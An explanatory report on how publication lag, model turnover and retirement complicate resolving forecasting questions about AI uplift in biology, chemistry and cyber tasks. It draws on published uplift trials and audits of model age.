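# Publication lag and model turnover as hazards in resolving forecasting questions about AI uplift

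## What an uplift question asks and what it needs in order to resolve

Forecasting questions about AI uplift concern how AI models affect what people can do. Most ask whether a study will find that people with access to an AI model do measurably better at some step towards a biological, chemical or cyber attack than people without it. Forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the answer. Later an administrator compares the published evidence with rules that the question's author wrote in advance, records an answer and scores the forecasts.

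The answers matter for AI governance because developers have tied safety commitments to uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites three of these commitments. OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Anthropic committed to identifying models that "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google committed to tracking assistance with high-impact cyber attacks.

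Such a question is hard to settle. Experiments with human participants take months, and more time, known as the publication lag, passes between the end of data collection and the public release of the result. Meanwhile, developers release new models and change the safeguards on existing ones, so a newly published result often concerns a model that its developer has already replaced. If the question's author did not plan for this, the question can resolve wrongly, or forecasters can dispute its resolution.

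### Uplift and how researchers measure it

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance at a task caused by access to an AI model. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this, usually by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. Researchers usually limit the control group, which works without the model, to ordinary internet resources. People who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who do not. Random assignment tends to spread those differences evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute a large gap in results to the model.

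Suppose that 100 novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, attempt a laboratory task, 50 with access to an AI model and 50 in a control group without it. Twenty people succeed with the model (40%) and ten succeed without it (20%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and the ratio of the two success rates is 2. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this ratio as the main measure of uplift, with a value of 1 meaning that the model made no difference. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, or successes relative to failures, in the two groups. The odds are 20 to 30 with the model and 10 to 40 without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The same results could therefore be reported as a doubling or a near tripling of performance, depending on the measure.

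A ratio from 100 people is also imprecise. In this example, a conventional 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from about 1.04 to 3.8. The ratio is even less precise when successes are rare. If two people in 50 succeed with the model and one in 50 without it, the ratio is again 2, but it depends on a single person. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that case as a flag for a new capability, which may suit a safety team, but a question's administrator could not use the flag to determine whether performance "doubled".

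The control group needs as much care as the group with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can turn to commercial AI tools after hours. Either kind of access tends to shrink the measured uplift. In the example, suppose five of the 50 control participants secretly use the model and succeed at the same 40% rate as the group given it. The control group's expected successes rise from ten to eleven, its success rate rises from 20% to 22%, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8.

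Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance from one model version to the next. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is narrower still, comparing the model with publicly available research and tools, as most studies do, but restricting the threat to weapons scenarios with at least 100 casualties. If a question does not define "uplift", a forecaster cannot tell whether success at a harmless laboratory exercise would count.

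### The parts of a forecasting question

An invented example, of the kind a careful author might write on a first attempt, shows the parts of an uplift question: "Will a randomized study published by 31 December 2026 show that access to a frontier AI model at least doubles novices' success at a specified laboratory task?" A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

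Every question has an opening date, when forecasters can start submitting predictions, and a closing date, after which they cannot change them. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, add a resolution date, when the platform expects the outcome to be definite. That date is often a guess. Only the period stated in the question's text is binding, so the guidelines require question writers to include it. In the invented question, the period ends on 31 December 2026, the deadline.

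The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcome counts as YES, NO or a given number. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Administrators follow the text wherever they can, because forecasters agreed to be scored on the text and not on what its author had in mind. In its guidelines, Metaculus recommends asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the criteria had or had not been met, a check it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

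The invented question is not yet specific enough to resolve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains a template for stating a trial result that covers the population, the form of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The invented question supplies a population (novices), an effect (at least double) and an outcome (success at a task that its author would have to specify). It describes the AI access only very loosely and gives no comparison or study period. It also needs a specific measure of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording several well-defined measures of success at key points along a laboratory protocol, and a study built that way may show a doubling at one step and none at another.

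Some of these gaps are easy to close. The comparison can be a control group with ordinary internet access, the author can name one final outcome, and "at least doubles" can mean that the observed success rate with the model is at least twice the rate without it, whatever the confidence interval. The remaining gaps all concern time and the identity of the model.

Administrators also need a resolution source, the publication or body whose information settles the question. The choice of source can determine the answer. The post *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, so the launch alone could not settle the question. Metaculus advises question writers to rely where possible on figures that a dependable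 public source releases regularly. Uplift questions rarely have such a source. They depend on a one-off paper that may not exist when the question opens, and its authors have no obligation to publish by a given date.

The paper may also lack the details that an administrator needs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, nine were public, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. If those three stay unpublished, their results won't affect a question that counts only published work, even if one of them found a tenfold improvement.

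A question in the form "Will X happen by this date?" resolves to NO by default if no qualifying evidence appears by the deadline. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof tips a question towards NO, and accepts this in some cases, provided that there is a clear way to reach either answer. The burden in the invented question is heavy because somebody must fund a randomized trial, run it, find a large effect and publish in time. The question could therefore resolve to the same NO whether a good study found little uplift, nobody ran one, or a study found a doubling but was still being written up.

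When neither answer to a question would be fair, the question can be annulled, which means closing it without an answer and scoring no forecasts on it. Metaculus has two forms of annulment. Its administrators resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when they cannot establish what happened, for example because reports conflict, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them or rested on an assumption that failed. Uplift questions are more likely to run into the second problem, because people can read in the paper what the researchers did and still disagree about whether the question covers it.

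### Four dates and where they fall

How an uplift question resolves depends on four dates: when the model is released, when the data are collected, when the result is published and when the question closes. A question's author tends to picture them in that order, with the tested model still current at the end. This is optimistic because, as Vaccaro and colleagues describe, frontier models advance from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. The following timeline, also invented, applies the earlier example of 100 novices to the invented question.

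| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | A developer releases Model A |
| 1 April to 31 May 2026 | Researchers collect data from novices with and without Model A |
| 1 September 2026 | The developer releases Model B, the successor to Model A |
| 31 December 2026 | The deadline passes with no qualifying study, and the question resolves NO |
| 1 February 2027 | The researchers publish: 40% success with Model A, 20% without |

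The publication lag is eight months. The model age, counted from the release of the newest model tested to the publication of the result, is a year. When the question resolves NO, the researchers have had their data for seven months. If they had published the same data in December, the question would have resolved YES. That answer would have been correct under the criteria, but it would have described a model whose successor, which the study did not test, was already three months old.

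The invented question has four weak points:

- The deadline can fall between the collection of the data and the publication of the result, so that the answer depends on how fast the authors write.
- It sets no limit on the age of the model, so a 2026 paper about a model from 2023 may count as much as one about a model released that spring, if "frontier" means frontier at the time of testing.
- The word "model" may refer to a product name, to one dated build of that product or to a choice of several products, and a result for one of these need not hold for another.
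- It is silent on safeguards, so a test of a version without the usual refusals and filters counts in the same way as a test of the version that the public uses.

Wording the task or the success rate carefully does not fix any of these weaknesses. They are also not specific to biology. A question that replaced the laboratory task with "produce a specified harmless chemical" or "break into a test network" would have the same form and the same weaknesses.

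The evidence is less evenly spread across subjects. Fifteen of the 16 studies in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues were randomized trials. Biology was the largest subject, with six studies, and the rest covered cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine and other fields. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI models on harmful tasks. Six concern biological threats, one covers questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, one covers chemical or biological attack plans, and one is a cybersecurity challenge. In the cybersecurity challenge, the same 62 volunteers worked under both conditions instead of in separate groups.

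Within biology, the tasks range from planning to bench work. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without an AI model and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cautions that the models dated from the summer of 2023. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices who worked on biology problems at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 153 novices, which they describe as the largest in a physical laboratory. A question author who wants to resolve a question with a randomized result is most likely to find one in biology, because the record for chemical and cyber tasks is much thinner.

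## How long an uplift study takes to reach the public

Researchers who run an uplift study must design and test the tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, run the trial, grade the work, analyse the data and decide whether the results are safe to publish. The best-documented example is the trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures the capabilities of frontier AI in synthetic biology, ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, a publication lag of 180 days.

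The project as a whole took much longer, requiring the dedicated attention of four people for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. Righetti wrote that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is far too short for a trial of this kind. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

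Righetti thinks finding people who could keep a large trial running from day to day was a bigger obstacle than money. He puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for models) at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive. He also thinks later trials can go faster without losing rigour, because the team has learned a lot about how to run them.

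### Design, approval and recruitment

A laboratory trial needs tasks that novices rarely complete without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, the model can't raise the success rate much, but if successes are too rare, the ratio between the two groups' success rates is very imprecise. Researchers pilot the tasks to find the right difficulty, and they can still get it wrong.

Active Site's team ran pilot simulations and consulted experts before choosing the trial's size. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On those figures, about 150 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies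 may need larger pilots or longer trials. Either would make the results more informative but delay them.

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States illustrates the pilot stage. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the researchers describe how ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, in which bacteria receive a new gene and produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model together with the internet, and five had the internet alone. The results depend heavily on which outcome a reader picks:

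| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

A question that asked whether this study found a doubling could resolve YES on the first outcome and NO on the other two, and one participant's bad day could change any of those resolutions. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group's results overstate what novices could do alone. The researchers present the study as a test of whether laboratory uplift is measurable, and they acknowledge its lack of statistical power.

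While preparing its study, the Los Alamos team first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech as well as text. Volunteers found the interface distracting, and the model's instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to o1 for the study it reported. Anyone who wrote a forecasting question about the study before the switch and specified the model would have specified the wrong one.

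Both teams had to obtain ethics approval before enrolling anyone. Active Site also needed approval from a biosafety committee, and had to submit protocol amendments as well as the original protocol. One amendment came on the second day of the trial, when so few participants were passing the introductory task that the team added an easier threshold for moving on. Righetti lists approval among the time-consuming steps but doesn't say how long it takes. The Los Alamos researchers estimate that design, approval, testing and interpretation together could take weeks to months. That is much less than Active Site's year, but the Los Alamos study had ten participants and a three-day task.

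Active Site advertised for novices at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events around Boston. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques and had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The team wanted 160 people and enrolled 153. It assigned all of them to their groups in a single batch, after each had completed safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, so slow recruitment would have delayed the whole trial. Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder, partly because experts are more difficult to recruit.

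### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven participants could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks were the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team chose low-risk materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose their own materials.

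The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI achieved this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The control group seems to have followed the rules well enough. Four members admitted to occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

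The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, all except DNA assembly. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, this gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. The estimated increase in success on a typical task of this kind was 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the three core tasks, the estimated increase was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

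The trial produced a ratio below 1 on its primary endpoint and ratios above 1 in its pooled analysis. None of them reaches the doubling that the invented question requires. A question that asked only whether the trial "found uplift" would be open to dispute, since a forecaster could cite either the 0.79 or the 1.4 from the paper's results. The primary endpoint is the better basis for resolving it, because the researchers committed to that endpoint before they saw any data.

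The available models changed during the trial. On the first day, participants with AI could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August (day 28 of 39), the day OpenAI released it, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August (day 35). Participants could therefore use GPT-5 for at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five. Someone resolving a question about "uplift from GPT-5" could cite this trial because it included GPT-5, but most of the work took place before GPT-5 was released.

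Adding new models was reasonable, because somebody trying to learn laboratory work in August 2025 would presumably have switched to the newer model too. As a result, though, the trial measured the effect of access to whatever the three developers offered that summer, and nobody can isolate the contribution of any one model.

### Six months from the last session to publication

Grading began well before the trial ended. Two coordinators collected samples from both groups and passed them to the graders in mixed batches, so that the graders could not tell who had used AI. DNA sequences came back within 24 hours. Laboratory grading therefore probably accounts for little of the 180 days.

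The team still had decisions to make after the last session. It lowered the success threshold for virus production because the small amounts of DNA it had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. It did this before anyone involved in the analysis knew which participants had used AI, which guards against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to favor one group. An independent committee of three, who also didn't know which participants had used AI, decided who had attended often enough to be included in the supporting analysis.

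The low number of successes then complicated the analysis. The statistical test in the original registration works poorly when successes are rare, so the team specified a different one. It later built the pooled model and traced how far each participant got through the steps of each task. The team also had logs of searches and conversations with the models to review, and Righetti mentions the difficulty of reading hundreds of pages to find where a model gave bad advice.

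Uplift studies on dangerous subjects also have to clear a security review. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing Active Site's results and authorised their release. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. If the board had refused, the trial would have been complete, but only the people involved would have known the answer to its main question.

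Hong and colleagues don't break the 180 days down into grading, analysis, writing and review, so a forecaster can use the total to estimate the next trial's lag but has little basis for predicting which stage would speed up or slow down. The people running a trial know far more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Active Site told the institute about the trial in August 2025, six months before the public could read the result, and the institute then collected forecasts of it.

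The paper came out as a preprint, which researchers release without waiting for a journal's peer review, so a question that accepts only peer-reviewed results would need a later deadline. Reviewers can also make requests that are hard to meet in an uplift study. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking why the researchers had not tried some other model. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on another model, but to repeat a trial with human participants they would have to recruit a new group of people.

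### Model age in three published studies

The dates of Active Site's trial are unusually complete. The table below compares them with those of the Los Alamos pilot and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which novices worked at a computer. All three studies are in biology.

| Study | Newest model tested | Test dates | Published | Model age |
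|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | GPT-5, released 7 August 2025 | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 195 days |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale AI and SecureBio) | Claude Opus 4, released May 2025 | Before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 | 2026 | More than 7 months |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Los Alamos) | OpenAI o1, released in full December 2024 | Not stated | 15 December 2025 | About 12 months |

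Model age is counted from the newest model, which makes some of these studies look more current than they are. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Scale AI and SecureBio's data collection, and only 11% of participants used it, while the rest used older models. In Active Site's trial, every model participants had on the first day was at least 237 days old when the paper appeared, about six weeks more than the figure in the table. If a question sets a maximum model age, its author should therefore say whether one late addition satisfies it or whether the limit applies to the models participants used for most of the work.

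The Los Alamos paper does not give its test dates. If a question requires that researchers collected their data within a certain period, an administrator could not check this from the paper and would have to write to its authors or make a judgement.

### How uplift studies compare with other research on AI

Published research on generative AI often tests old models. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026, on subjects including medicine, education, coding and social behaviour. For each study, Iacono counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. The middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939 days.

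Model age differed greatly by publication route. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The remaining item, a laboratory report, had a model age of 49 days. But a fast final step to publication does not guarantee a recent model. One study appeared three days after its acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had newest models between 455 and 722 days old.

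Of the 40 studies, 35 included at least one model family in which the developer had already released a successor by the time the study appeared. Only three had clearly rerun some or all of their tests on a successor model, and one more had added a late test of a newer model without presenting it as an update. Many of these studies could have repeated their tests by sending the same questions to a new model. An uplift trial is harder to repeat because it needs new participants, so if researchers seldom update the easier studies, people writing forecasting questions should not count on them to update a trial.

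All three uplift studies in the table came out as preprints, but their model ages are several times the median for preprints in Iacono's audit and closer to those of the journal articles. This is most likely because much of the delay in an uplift study comes before publication, during weeks of human testing and months of analysis, so skipping peer review avoids only part of it. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, and question writers should not use 56 days to estimate how soon an uplift preprint will follow a model's release.

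The audit does not single out uplift studies. Iacono chose its 40 studies by judgement, not at random, to cover a wide variety of work, so the medians describe those studies, not the whole field. Every study included an OpenAI model. One person did all the coding, and no second coder checked it. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped to find studies, reconcile dates, make calculations and draft the paper over two days, although Iacono checked the sources and made the final decisions. Iacono published the coding of each study, so anyone who doubts a date can check it. The audit is good evidence that long gaps are common, but weaker evidence for any particular number of days.

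### Studies that stay unpublished

Non-publication is a worse problem than delay for a question that needs a public result. Paskov and colleagues recorded three of the 16 studies in their interviews as not expected to be published, and a question could not count those three however long it stayed open.

The true share may be higher. Paskov and colleagues found experts by reviewing published uplift studies and then asking those experts to suggest others, which tends to find people who publish. Despite repeated attempts to reach more, they interviewed only one expert who worked at an AI company, out of 16, and they think limits on disclosure are the likely reason. Developers' own pre-release trials are therefore probably underrepresented. On the other hand, they conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, and some of the four studies then under review may have been published since.

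The studies that stay private are unlikely to be a random selection. If researchers or their funders withhold a result for security reasons, it may be because the model helped a great deal. Outsiders cannot verify this, but it would mean that public studies understate uplift, and that a question restricted to them is more likely to resolve NO regardless of what models can do. Commercial secrecy could have the same effect if a developer preferred not to advertise a dangerous capability. Contracts can sometimes help. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a research team can secure the right to publish in its agreement with a developer, though a team that depends on the developer for access may have little bargaining power.

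### Waiting for a second trial

Active Site's trial remained the main evidence on laboratory uplift long after its models had aged. More than a year after the last session, the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the trial for the finding that AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

Researchers have continued to publish new analyses of the old data. On 6 November 2026, 441 days after the last session, a team from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), a study of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Many people had attributed the weak result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Bad advice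 is a second possible explanation, and newer models could fix that problem. The team also found that a 2026 model correctly answered questions about DNA assembly that mid-2025 models had got wrong.

No novices went back into the laboratory with the 2026 model, so this comparison does not repeat the trial. This matters for a question about "a study published in 2026", because the comparison was published in 2026 and includes a 2026 model, but its human data come from the summer of 2025. A careless administrator could count it as fresh evidence of uplift from current models. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have come out by early November 2026, although Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study.

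Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside the faster benchmark tests that developers can run on each new model. This would help, but the published evidence would still lag behind the newest models. Active Site's first trial took 237 days from its first session to publication. If a new trial began every six months and took equally long, the second would start almost two months before the first trial's results came out. When each trial's results were published, the models that participants had used from the start would be at least 237 days old, or almost eight months. Just before the next trial's results were published, those models would be nearly 14 months old.

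## How fast tested models are replaced, and what an old result still shows

A model is superseded when its developer releases a newer one in the same family. An uplift result for the older model is still valid, but it is less relevant to what people now use. Once the developer retires the older model by withdrawing it, outsiders can't repeat the test. Retirement can come long after supersession. For example, Anthropic superseded Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 after 75 days but kept Opus 4 available for another ten months.

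### How often a stronger model appears

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also worked out which model had the highest score at each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

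If a team had finished testing the leading model at any point in 2024 or 2025 and then taken 180 days to publish, as Active Site did, at least one higher-scoring model would have come out before publication. Between Active Site's last session in August 2025 and its publication in February 2026, developers released six record-setting models on four dates: GPT-5 Pro in October, Gemini 3 Pro in November, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February. The record rose from GPT-5's 150.0 to 155.9.

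Some of these records mean little on their own. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Epoch AI's release dates allow a direct count of successors within each model family. Losing the lead to a rival company's model does not count as supersession here. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in just over a year, at intervals of 42 to 111 days. OpenAI released four successors to GPT-5 in its main line by late April 2026, at intervals of 28 to 98 days. The typical interval in both families was a little over two months, so an uplift study that takes six months to publish will usually describe a model two or three versions old.

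### How long tested models stay available

Retirement is slower, but Anthropic has already retired most of the Claude models in the published biology trials. The table combines Epoch AI's release dates with the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and participants in Active Site's trial could use Opus 4 and the other two models in the table.

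| Model | Released | Days until a successor | Retired | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 87 | 19 February 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 130 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |

Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month that the study using it appeared, so readers had almost no time to repeat the work on that model. When Active Site's paper came out, Opus 4 had 117 days left, which gave readers slightly more time. But the original trial had taken more than twice that long from first session to publication.

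Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Active Site's sessions alone lasted 58 days, so a team that started recruiting when the notice arrived could not finish an equivalent trial in time. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the underlying models and hopes to make them publicly available again, but gives no date.

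A model's retirement date also depends on the platform. Anthropic's dates cover only the platforms it operates, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own. Snowflake, whose data platform offers models from several developers, planned to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 28 April, more than two months after Anthropic did, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026). If a question requires that a model still be "available", its author should name the provider.

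Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used an AI model to find model names in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or had set a retirement date within two years of publication. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication. Where a retirement date existed, it fell about 18 months after publication on average.

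More than half of that 42% comes from two old models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had scheduled for retirement on the same day, 23 October 2026. If OpenAI postponed that date, the figure would fall considerably. It would rise as developers eventually set dates for models that had none at the time of the count. The preprint also contains small contradictions, such as 182 papers on GPT-5 in one place and 170 in another. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate for biomedical research, and few of the papers behind it involved anything like an uplift trial.

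The same preprint lists scheduled retirement dates in 2026 for three other models from the biology trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro (20 October) and GPT-5 (11 December) were both available in Active Site's trial, and the Los Alamos researchers tested o1 (23 October). If developers keep to these dates, by the end of 2026 outsiders will not be able to repeat any of the three trials with its original set of models.

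Models can disappear much faster from services that host models from many developers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an August 2026 check of 15 models that the same researchers had named in a study two months earlier. Ten were no longer available, and an error message that gave a retirement date confirmed that this was not a temporary fault.

Model retirement is only one reason outsiders can't repeat published work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's services and found only five fit for reproduction. Some of the rest relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, but others had missing code or did not state which model version they tested.

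### The withdrawal of Codex in 2023

A developer can also withdraw a model while researchers are still collecting data. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how 120 students at three American institutions described programming problems to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Each student received eight problems from a set of 48. During the study, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week, but it later postponed the withdrawal until early 2024.

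According to *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023), earlier papers, including one by the same team, became difficult to reproduce when OpenAI discontinued a Codex model that year. The two accounts give different dates for the end of access, perhaps because some users kept access longer than others.

If OpenAI had kept to its first announcement, Nguyen and colleagues would have had to stop early or switch models partway through. A forecasting question about the study's result with Codex might then have resolved NO, or needed annulment, because of a company's product decision rather than the students' performance. Sixty days' notice is much better than a week, but it would not protect a trial of Active Site's length if the notice came before the first session.

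### The argument for carrying a result forward

Since studies will keep describing superseded models, forecasters and policymakers need to know what an old result implies about a new model. Suppose that a trial found a doubling of novices' success with Model A, and that the developer has since released Model B. People often assume that Model B must provide at least as much uplift. That conclusion follows if four premises hold:

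1. Model B is at least as capable at the task as Model A.
2. It is at least as willing to help.
3. People can make at least as good use of it.
4. The control group would perform no better today than it did in the original trial.

The first three premises ensure that the success rate with the model does not fall, and the fourth ensures that the success rate without it does not rise. Uplift, measured as the ratio of the first rate to the second, therefore can't shrink. If any premise fails, uplift may still be just as large, but the old trial alone no longer supports the claim.

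**Capability** is usually the safest premise, because successors tend to score higher on benchmarks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year, Claude models went from scoring below experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably exceeding them. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, marginally below GPT-5, so the two were indistinguishable on this measure. An overall score can also rise because of better mathematics or coding while performance on a particular laboratory task stays the same.

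Developers often strengthen safeguards as capability increases, so a more capable successor may refuse requests that its predecessor answered. For example, Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons-related requests with Claude Opus 4 because the model was more capable. Refusals can also increase without a new release. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that between the design and the start of a cybersecurity study, a model became noticeably less cooperative after an update that did not change its name.

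**Use.** People may not know what to ask even a capable and cooperative model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices were not getting the models to do all they already could, so a more capable successor would not necessarily have raised their scores by much.

This premise probably becomes easier to satisfy over time. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete novice would show little uplift at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Growing skill would increase uplift even if developers released nothing new. It also makes trials harder to compare. If a 2027 trial finds more uplift than a 2025 trial, the model may be better, the participants may be more skilled at using it, or both.

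The fourth premise, about the control group, is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because ordinary search results now include AI-written answers. To exclude these answers, researchers in the Scale AI and SecureBio study told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI overviews. They also logged every use of the models on their own platform, but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

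A new trial that blocks AI in its control group measures what a model adds to the internet as it was before AI. This keeps the trial comparable with older ones, but the control group resembles fewer and fewer real people. Allowing AI-written search answers makes the control group realistic and tends to reduce the measured uplift. The trial then measures what the model adds to the help that people already get.

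This choice can change the answer to a question. In the earlier example, the original trial found 40% success with the model and 20% without it, a ratio of 2. Suppose a newer model raises success to 50%, while AI-written search answers raise the control group's success to 30%. The difference is still 20 percentage points, but the ratio falls to about 1.7. A question on whether AI "at least doubles" success would change from YES to NO, even though novices in both groups had become more likely to succeed.

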